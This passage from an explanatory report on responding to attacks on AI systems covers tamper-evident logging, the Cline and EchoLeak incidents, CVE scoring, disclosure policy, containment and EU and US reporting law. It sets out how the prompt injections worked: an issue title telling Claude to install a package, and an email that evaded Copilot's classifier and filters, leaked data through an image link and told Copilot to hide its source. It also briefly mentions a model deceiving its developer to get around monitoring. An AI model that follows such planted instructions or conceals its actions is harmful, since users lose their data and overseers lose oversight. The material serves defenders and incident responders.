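| Remedy | Cline removed the workflow, replaced its keys and kept the shared cache away from publishing | Known |

An incident's end date can depend on how the field is worded. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal. If removing the workflow counts as a return to normal, the incident ended on 9 February, eight days before the unauthorised release. A template for attacks should have separate fields for the date the way in was closed and the date the attacker's access was cut off.

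Three of the five blanks concern Claude. The public can find out what the agent was permitted to do and what software its deployer shipped afterwards, but not what the agent did in between. Khan's tests showed that the attack works. Claude probably also obeyed the title on 28 January, since the nightly releases that followed failed, but only a record of that day's run could confirm it.

Because the model version is missing, another company that uses Claude to sort bug reports can't tell whether it has the same model, or whether a later one would have ignored the title.

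### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Even a detailed log is worthless as evidence if somebody has edited it. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes. Cline used one to check the unauthorised release and found that the main program file had the same fingerprint as in the previous version, which established that the attacker had not changed it.

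In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses a related design.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. A toy version can give each event a number and start with a fingerprint of 0. It then computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the event's number and keeping the last three digits.

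| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer 52 asks about a lamp | 0 × 7 + 52 = 52 | 052 |
| 2 | Chatbot reads review 418 | 52 × 7 + 418 = 782 | 782 |
| 3 | Chatbot opens order 730 | 782 × 7 + 730 = 6,204 | 204 |
| 4 | Chatbot sends email 96 | 204 × 7 + 96 = 1,524 | 524 |

Suppose review 418 is the planted one, and an employee who failed to remove it changes entry 2 to review 305. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 669 for that entry, but the log still has 782. If the employee replaces 782 with 669, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation gives 413 but the log has 204. The employee can correct that too, then change the last fingerprint to 987. The chain is now consistent, and a checker who has only the altered log will find nothing wrong.

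The shop can prevent this by sending the last fingerprint, 524, to an outsider such as its auditor before anyone has a reason to cheat. The altered chain ends in 987, so the auditor would notice the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system with a function that returns the latest fingerprint so that the operator can store it elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that any log the operator controls still requires everyone else to trust the operator.

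The auditor should also record the number of entries. If somebody deletes the last of four entries, the first three still form an unbroken chain, and *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that a shortened log is indistinguishable from one that was always short. With both the fingerprint and the count, the auditor can check the fourth entry even after the log has grown to thousands. Entries added since the last handover are unprotected, so if the shop sends a fingerprint once a day, an employee can rewrite that day's events until it is sent.

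The toy function would be useless in practice because its fingerprints are easy to forge. After changing the review, the employee could also change order 730 to order 521, which would make the third fingerprint 204 again. The designers of SHA-256 made its fingerprints long and unpredictable so that nobody can feasibly find such a substitute.

### Why the chain cannot prove that a log is true or complete

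A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it can't show that the entries were accurate or complete to begin with. If the chatbot had originally written "review 305", that false entry would have a valid fingerprint. If it had never recorded the email, the other three entries would still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A busy system can also lose entries without any attacker, which is why *Separation of Duties* asks whether a log stays complete under heavy load.

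Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that checking for missing actions requires a second record that the agent does not write. In an invented case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail are separate systems, and each keeps its own records.

For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. For a second, the agent's log contains a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the message, but the permission server has no record of approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, the firm's statement is false. A third email also has no recorded permission, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao would call this case undecidable, which seems right, because a missing log, unlike a complete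 log with no approval in it, can't show that the email was unapproved.

An auditor who had only the agent's log would have accepted the confirmation for the second email. An "approved" entry is therefore weak evidence when the agent could have written it without anyone's approval.

The furniture shop can make the same comparison with its mail server. An email that appears only in the server's log was left out of the chatbot's, while one that appears only in the chatbot's log either failed to go out or never existed. This comparison still misses data that leaves by another route. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the text leaked through requests for web pages, which a mail server doesn't record. So the shop needs an independent record of every route by which its chatbot can send data, which is another reason to give the chatbot few such routes.

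### Privacy and storage

The most serious objection to detailed logging is that it creates a large new collection of private information. An assistant that reads someone's email would have to log the email, including messages from people who never agreed to use the assistant. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what an investigation needs and replacing names with codes, but they acknowledge that researchers have identified people in such data. They also acknowledge that collecting less can make it impossible to trace an attack.

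*aiAuthZ* describes a system in which a hash chain covers a fingerprint of each message, and the encrypted message is stored alongside the chain. The operator can erase the message after a set period and still verify the chain, and so keeps proof that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was.

Someone could still recover a short item such as a phone number from its fingerprint by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number and comparing them, unless the system mixes in a secret random value. Erasing the content also removes the evidence of any attack that nobody has noticed yet. A deployer might reasonably delete most conversations quickly and keep tool calls longer, since the calls usually contain less private text and are more useful to an investigator.

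Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. If the shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day of 80 kilobytes each, a year of them takes up about 290 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Agents can produce far more, because the model rereads all the accumulated text at every step. Logging 400 kilobytes at each of 50 steps would take up 20 megabytes per task. But the log needs to store each piece of text only once, along with a note of which pieces the model had at each step. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest logging only a version number for outside data, unless the data has no versions or the agent can change it. Storing video from face checks would cost much more, and so would paying people to read any of these logs.

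### Trade secrets and attacks on the reporting system

Companies also worry that reports will reveal how their products work. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who attacks a system whose owner has to report incidents, hoping the report will contain something confidential. They suggest different levels of detail for the public, people who need to reproduce the incident, and courts. Public reports would use broad categories and avoid narrative.

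Describing attacks only in broad categories protects secrets, but it would have removed most of what other companies could learn from the Cline attack. "Prompt injection, stolen key" leaves out the shared cache that connected the two. To protect the company, a confidential group of deployers could receive the full sequence of events without the names. Aviation shows that this can work. EU aviation rules make reporting compulsory, require identifying details to be removed, and protect those who report from punishment.

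Publishing only totals can still reveal details of a single report. Suppose a regulator announces that five companies reported stolen keys last month, three of them through bug-report bots. If a competitor had submitted four of the reports under false names and mentioned such a bot in two of them, it could subtract its own reports and learn that the fifth company lost its key through a bot. A regulator can make this harder by verifying who sends reports, though that conflicts with anonymous reporting.

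Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own log, and that an attacker who knows what a report covers may design an attack that the report would miss. Having separate software write the log, and giving the agent no permission to change it, solves the first problem fairly well. Independent records help with the second, but an attacker may find a method that none of them records.

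Incident reports can also carry an attack. An accurate report of the Cline incident would quote the issue title, which contained an instruction for Claude to install a package. If a regulator used an AI agent to sort reports, the agent might follow that instruction. Any AI that processes incident reports should therefore be unable to run commands or send messages, as should a bot that sorts bug reports from strangers.

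## How should an organisation respond to an attack or a reported flaw?

An organisation may learn about a weakness in its AI system from a researcher who reports it privately, or from an attack already under way. A private report usually leaves time to find the cause and prepare a fix. During an attack, the organisation may have to switch off parts of the system before it understands what went wrong.

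### EchoLeak: a flaw found before any known harm

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It can read the same emails and files as the employee using it. Aim Security, a startup that sells AI security tools, spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. In January 2025 it found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email, a flaw it called EchoLeak.

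*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email to an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot, written like an ordinary request to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

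Microsoft had several safeguards against this attack. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email's businesslike wording got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing a link. The program would load images only from approved addresses, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other websites. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

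Aim and the press called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to use Copilot, but an employee with access to it will probably do so eventually.

Aim chose coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and delays publication while the supplier prepares a fix. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw. He explained that the right teams at Microsoft had to get involved and learn about a new kind of problem.

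Aim's delay in publishing was probably justified, because Microsoft was working on the flaw and only Microsoft could repair it. Publishing in January would have shown criminals the method while customers could do little except stop using Copilot. Waiting still carried a risk, since a criminal could have found the same flaw during those months. Khan had much less reason to keep waiting, because Cline left his private report unanswered for more than five weeks.

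### What a CVE entry records

The public record of EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international catalogue that gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Microsoft wrote this entry, as suppliers often do for their own products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the entry, which describes the flaw in one sentence.

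A CVE entry is most useful to someone who runs the faulty software themselves. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let attackers steal the contents of private bug reports. The entry gives the exact versions affected, such as 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4, so an administrator can check their own version and decide whether to update.

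EchoLeak's entry has a dash instead of a version number because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft published the entry only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The entry would have helped customers more if it had given the dates when Copilot was vulnerable, because they could then have searched emails from that period for suspicious instructions. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow suppliers to identify an affected product by dates as well as versions.

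Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored EchoLeak's severity differently on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which counts as critical, while the NVD gave it 7.5, which counts as high.

NVD and Microsoft both gave the flaw 3.9 for how easily an attacker could exploit it. NVD gave it 3.6 for impact, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft gave it 4.7 for impact, partly because it thought an attacker might alter some data as well as read it. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, in which case CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08. Its score was therefore (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3.

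The judgement about spread accounts for more than half of the gap, since it alone would have raised NVD's score to 8.6. That judgement is difficult to make about an AI assistant, because the damage spread only if Copilot and the mailbox it reads count as separate systems. To decide how worried to be, a deployer would also need to know how much confidential material it had let Copilot read, which neither score reflects.

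### Flaws that many products share

EchoLeak was an unusually sophisticated version of a common attack. Willison notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen products had already suffered from prompt injections that hid private data in a link. These attacks all exploit the tendency of language models to follow instructions in the text they read. A catalogue that lists flaws by product is poorly suited to recording a weakness that so many products share.

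NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE entry should help users find and fix a particular weakness. A separate entry for each model that attackers can trick would only repeat the general point that attackers can trick models. The article compares a model to a database that runs any query it receives, and places the fault in the application that passes on a malicious query. It allows a possible exception for a deliberately poisoned model, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

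The CVE programme's working group on AI told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications that use models. NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion, although it develops AI models itself and so benefits if other people's applications get the blame.

The CVE rules that took effect in August 2026 forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from basing a decision solely on a product's use of AI. When many products are vulnerable because they use the same outside functionality, the number of entries depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each insecure product gets its own entry. The furniture shop could have restricted its chatbot's emails to the customer's own address, so its leak would be a flaw in the shop's application. If it can't, the rules require a single entry for the shared functionality. For prompt injection, that could mean one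 entry covering language models in general, which nobody could close until prompt injection was solved for all of them.

The rules also advise against treating it as a vulnerability when an attacker merely gets past an imperfect detector, so fooling Microsoft's classifier with businesslike wording would probably not have justified an entry. But the link filter and the Teams service had specific faults that Microsoft could fix, so EchoLeak fits the catalogue much better than one would expect of an attack that began with prompt injection.

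The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a separate catalogue of general types of weakness. In it, CWE-1427 covers prompts built so that a model can confuse outside input with the developer's instructions. But EchoLeak's CVE entry uses CWE-74, a broad category for all injection attacks, so a search for CWE-1427 to count prompt injection flaws would miss one of the best-known examples. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort the CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, supply-chain flaws and flaws unrelated to AI. Consistent labels would make this sorting much easier.

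In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues are more pessimistic, expecting established reporting methods to fail for AI security. They point out that companies often keep models and training data secret, so others cannot reproduce an attack. It can also be unclear who must fix the weakness. They want an independent third party to oversee reports and advise the organisations involved. EchoLeak suggests that the existing process can work, if slowly, when one company controls the whole product. If different companies had supplied the model, the assistant and the email service, each could have waited for the others to act.

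### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its provider trained it to refuse. Whether a company treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as vulnerabilities affects whether anyone investigates a report and whether the finder gets a reward. Many companies run bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure and bug bounty policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

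They then checked which kinds of flaw the policies accepted. Model extraction (copying a model by attacking it) was in scope in 90% of cases, prompt injection in 71%, jailbreaks in 27%, and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in 17%. These percentages must refer to the companies that took a position on each flaw, since so few mentioned AI-related flaws. The sample also left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website, like the furniture shop.

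Some researchers think a reported flaw should be judged by its outcome. If a command leaks private data, the harm to the victim is the same whether the command was written in English or computer code. The opposing argument is that a supplier can rarely patch a model to stop a jailbreak permanently, and that paying for reports of each new wording could be expensive without making the product safer.

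Prompt injection is better judged by its outcome. EchoLeak exposed other people's data, and Microsoft could repair the link filter. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because often only the person who typed it sees the result, and it may not expose anyone's private information. Some jailbreaks are still dangerous, such as those that reliably extract instructions for making a weapon. A company can accept jailbreak reports without paying for each one or requesting a CVE number, and a researcher with nowhere to send a report may publish it instead.

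Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The policies focused on technical flaws, while most of the incidents involved harmful or false content. The comparison probably exaggerates this mismatch, because the database relies heavily on news stories and journalists are more likely to report on an offensive chatbot than a stolen model. It therefore may not show that companies ignore the failures that affect the public most.

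### Protecting researchers who report flaws

A researcher who tests a company's system without permission may break its terms of use or even the law. Some disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the policy's rules. Piao and colleagues mention earlier criticism of AI companies for not offering such protection, and calls for stronger legal safeguards.

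The case for safe harbours is particularly strong when an AI system runs on the supplier's servers. Khan could test his attack on a copy of Cline's public project, but nobody outside Microsoft can copy Copilot, so researchers have to test the live service. A lack of legal protection may keep cautious researchers away, but it will not deter criminals.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in its systems. To prevent intruders from using the promise as an excuse, the company can require researchers to use their own accounts and data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and report it privately. The company cannot guarantee that a public prosecutor or another affected company will not take legal action.

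Inviting reports also creates work. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants complained of more duplicate reports, false positives and flaws that an AI tool had made up. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source projects, noted that long AI-generated reports can make real findings harder to assess. He wanted short reports with evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. For a prompt injection, the evidence should include the number of attempts and successes, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

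### Detecting an attack

Conventional monitors check whether a service is working, for example by counting failed requests, so a successful prompt injection may not trigger them. When the furniture shop's chatbot emailed customers' details to a stranger, every part of the system responded normally.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much monitors miss, using Microsoft's records of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents involving generative AI, compared with 13.7% of those involving other cloud services. Of the alarms that automated monitors raised, 11.0% were false for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for other services.

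These figures mostly concern reliability, so they don't show what share of *attacks* monitors miss. In the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely, the main symptom was poor performance in 49.8%, failed deployment in 35.7% and invalid output in 14.5%. Nearly half of the generative AI services were also still in development or preview, when monitoring is usually less mature. But users often had to report the invalid outputs, and many attacks on language models would look like invalid output. The share of attacks that only people notice could therefore be higher than 38.3%, though the study can't confirm that.

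AI providers also use detectors for harmful content. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that check inputs and outputs immediately, slower classifiers that examine suspicious conversations afterwards, and periodic reviews of combined logs. The reviews can find patterns that no single conversation would reveal, but some harm may have occurred by then.

A deployer may be unable to see an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, in which researchers hid instructions in an email and got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from the recipient's Gmail. As in the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the data left through OpenAI's servers, where the customer could not see it. Before an attack happens, a company that uses such an agent should find out which logs the provider keeps and how quickly it will share them.

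### Triage: is it an attack, and how bad is it?

Triage means deciding whether an alarm is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Many AI failures involve no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. Attacks have probably become more common since then, because companies have begun giving language models access to email and payments.

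Responders can't always tell quickly whether there was an attacker, and they often don't need to. If a shop's chatbot is sending customers' details to a stranger, the shop should stop it whether the cause is a planted review or a bug. It is more useful to ask first what the system can still reach, because the problem is much less urgent if the chatbot can only recommend products than if it can send emails.

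The next step is to save the evidence, because restarting an agent may erase the text it was working on, and deleting a planted review may destroy the only copy. Brennen recommends that a response policy explain how to track who has handled the affected systems and data, and include standard procedures for reproducing an incident.

Reproducing an attack on a language model takes more than one attempt. If an injected instruction works 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 attempts will all fail. An engineer who tried it 20 times could conclude that the report was wrong.

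### Containment before anyone understands the cause

Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The most useful recommendation in In-Q-Tel's 2024 guidebook on AI incidents is that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Investigators may need weeks to understand why a system failed, and somebody has to decide what it is allowed to do in the meantime.

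For the furniture shop, such a plan might compare measures like these. The times are only rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the email tool | Minutes | The planted review, and any other way to send data out |
| Revoke the chatbot's keys | Minutes, if the shop has a list of them | Data the attacker has already copied |
| Delete the planted review | Minutes to hours | Copies in the chatbot's memory or search index |
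| Clear poisoned memories | Hours to days | The weakness that let the attacker write them |
| Retrain a poisoned model | Weeks or more | Any poisoned training data that nobody found |

The shop should first switch off the email tool. This stops the known leak even if nobody understands it yet, and the chatbot can still answer questions about lamps. If the shop does not know what else the attacker could reach, switching off the whole chatbot would be safer. The plan should name someone who is authorised to make that decision at night or at the weekend, because an agent can do a lot of damage while employees look for a manager.

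Responders sometimes prefer to watch an attacker for a while to learn what they want and how they got in. Brennen says a policy should cover the choice between watching an attacker and stopping them. Watching is riskier with an agent that can send thousands of records in a few minutes. The shop could instead replace the email tool with an imitation that records each message but never sends it.

Cloud engineers also tend to restore the service first and repair the cause later. In Chen and colleagues' study of serious incidents, bugs in code caused 21.5% of the failures, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents by changing code and 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version or configuration. Rolling back is a good way to undo a faulty update, but after an attack it cannot get stolen data back and can reopen security holes that later versions had closed.

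### Removing the cause

Restarting an AI agent will not remove an instruction that an attacker planted in its saved notes, whereas restarting a conventional program often clears errors in its working memory. The organisation could restore the notes from a backup, but it would have to know when the attacker planted the instruction, and it would lose any legitimate notes saved after that backup. It should also look for notes that the agent wrote later while following the planted instruction.

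The effect of poisoned training data is harder to remove because it is spread across the model's weights. A deployer that rents the model from a provider cannot retrain it, and may have to switch to another model or restrict what the current one can do until the provider releases a replacement.

A fix should also stop variations of the attack. One repair that Chen and colleagues describe removed certain invisible characters that an attacker could use to hide instructions from people but not from the model. That was worth doing, but an attacker could still hide instructions in white text on a white background.

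Similar flaws can return after a fix, as happened with Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024, almost a year before EchoLeak. An email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, but the victim had to click the link for the data to leak. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but EchoLeak used the same combination of a malicious email, private data and an outgoing address, without needing a click. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records another Copilot flaw that let outsiders obtain information, but it does not explain the method, so that flaw may be unrelated.

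Testers should therefore vary the wording and language of the instructions, where they are hidden, and the route by which data leaves the system. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* similarly advises starting from known prompt injections and adapting them to the system being tested. Testers should try each variant many times, because one failed attempt does not rule out a flaw.

Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing embedded images and the missed type of link from outside content. It reportedly also gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. The second change protects against far more variants of the attack, because an instruction that Copilot never reads cannot influence it, but it also makes Copilot less helpful to people whose work depends on outside messages.

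### Recovery and review

Recovery should be gradual. The furniture shop could first restore the order tool, check its logs for a few days, and then restore the email tool with a limit on who can receive messages. Before restoring either tool, it should try each old key to confirm it no longer works, which would have exposed Cline's failed key replacement. It should also tell affected customers what the attacker received, and legal deadlines for this may fall before the investigation is finished.

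Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than incidents in other cloud services, with an average of 1.12 units of time compared with 0.65. Microsoft did not allow them to disclose how long a unit was. Incidents ended sooner when engineers had a written troubleshooting guide. The guides probably helped, but companies also tend to write them for familiar problems, which would be quicker to solve anyway.

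In the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues, frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness. A playbook is useful only if people have practised using it. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute exercises in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI failure. The furniture shop could run a cheap exercise of its own by asking staff one afternoon to switch off the email tool, to check whether anyone knows how.

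A review after the attack should establish why it was possible and why nobody noticed it sooner. If a customer reported the leak, the shop should find out which log entry could have triggered an alert. It should also check whether the customer's report reached the right employee quickly, since people will probably keep finding many of these failures before software does.

### Signs of a sound response that outsiders can check

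Customers and researchers can judge part of a company's preparation before an incident by checking whether it publishes an address for reporting flaws, a promised response time, a clear position on prompt injection and a safe harbour. A company with none of these may still respond well, but a researcher who finds a flaw will have no easy way to warn it.

A company's dates for an incident should match those given by people outside it. Aim and Microsoft agree that EchoLeak was fixed before it was published. Its CVE number was reserved on 9 April, which fits Gruss's account that Microsoft was working on the flaw that month. It is also a good sign if the person who reported a flaw has tested the fix and agrees that it works.

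A company's claim that nobody exploited a flaw needs supporting evidence. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected any customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists its exploitation as "none", but recorded this only three days after publication. An absence of complaints would also be weak evidence, because the attack told Copilot to hide where its instructions came from. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that could pass the data on, so it may have had logs that would show whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Neither its statement to Goldman nor the CVE entry mentions whether Microsoft searched such logs, or how far back they went.

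## Who must report an attack by law, to whom and how fast?

If the furniture shop were in the EU, it would normally have three days to report that its chatbot had emailed forty customers' details to a stranger. That deadline comes from data protection law, and it would be the same if an employee had sent the emails. The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty, but that duty doesn't cover a shop's chatbot. As of December 2026, a company is most likely to have to report an attack on its AI system under general laws on personal data and software security.

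### The duties in force in December 2026

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | To whom | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | A national regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | No |
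| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days as above; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for details, then a final report | Affected users get a warning |
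| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how the data is used | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours | Affected people, if the risk to them is high |
| US state breach laws | The organisation holding the data | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | Affected residents and, often, state officials | Varies; 30 days in Maine | Often; Maine publishes notices |
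| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |

The AI Act's time limits are the latest a provider may report. Article 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the harm or probably did. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authorities. Switching off an email tool to contain an attack would probably be allowed, but retraining a poisoned model to see whether the problem goes away might break the rule.

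The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet the binding duty in Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the official template requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Companies that sign the Code must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and keep the records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

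Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements. A manufacturer notifies the national team and ENISA at the same time through one website. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the one on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The national team normally passes reports on to its counterparts in other countries. According to the European Commission, the team may delay this in exceptional cases if there are good security reasons.

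Two American laws are missing from the table. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and gives developers 72 hours to report one. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a federal law of 2022, gives operators of services such as power grids 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Neither CIRCIA limit applies until a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026, so it is worth checking the rule's current status before relying on these limits.

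China also has a reporting duty, but it mainly concerns content. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require generative AI providers to remove unlawful output and to report both that output and misuse by users to the authorities.

### What makes an incident "serious" or "critical"?

Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and certain AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list excludes face checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a fraud in Europe like the one against the Chinese tax authority would probably not be reportable under Article 73.

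Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) point out that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance clarifies the definition a little by giving examples of an incident or malfunction, which according to the law firm Hunton include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime. An attacker can cause all of these, so an attack can qualify as a serious incident if it leads to one of the listed harms.

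The broadest of those harms is a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. If a prompt injection made a hiring tool leak applicants' files, the provider might therefore have to report the leak within 15 days under the AI Act, and the employer within 72 hours under data protection law.

California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

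- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is the only incident the developer must report before anyone is harmed. If someone stole a copy of a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Under the EU's template for general-purpose models, it would have to do so within five days.

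### Do reporting duties start before logging duties?

The AI Act also has rules on the evidence that incident reports depend on. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that none of these provisions specifies fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An agent's log could therefore comply with the Act without showing which tool had sent data out.

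In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the logging duties. Most requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logging and robustness, now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Formally, the reporting duty therefore starts 16 months before the logging duties for a hiring tool and two years before them for a medical device.

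The Omnibus appears to have brought the reporting duty forward for AI in some products, such as medical devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. The law's main purpose, however, was to give companies more time.

Because of this order of dates, a provider may have to explain an incident that it had no duty to log. The Omnibus also postponed the deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell the provider about a serious incident. But the provider's 15 days to report can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if a hospital waited two weeks to tell its supplier, the supplier could have only one day left.

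It is doubtful, however, that Article 73 binds anyone yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system legally has that status. The amended Article 111 raises a bigger doubt because it exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole Act except its outright bans. Read literally, it means that Article 73 binds nobody before that date, including providers of the hiring tools in use today.

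Digital Policy Alert and Pustozerova and colleagues both treat Article 73 as applying since August 2026. It would also be strange for legislators to leave its date unchanged if they expected it to have no effect. Still, the literal reading is hard to reject. The Commission could settle the matter in its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, notes that the guidance was still unpublished and that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise some AI systems.

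A cautious provider would keep logs and report serious incidents now, since neither costs much compared with defending a silence later.

### A compromised system that harms nobody

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty to report under Article 73 depends on harm, so an attacker's control of a system is not enough to trigger it. This is the article's main gap, and it will remain even when everyone agrees that the article applies.

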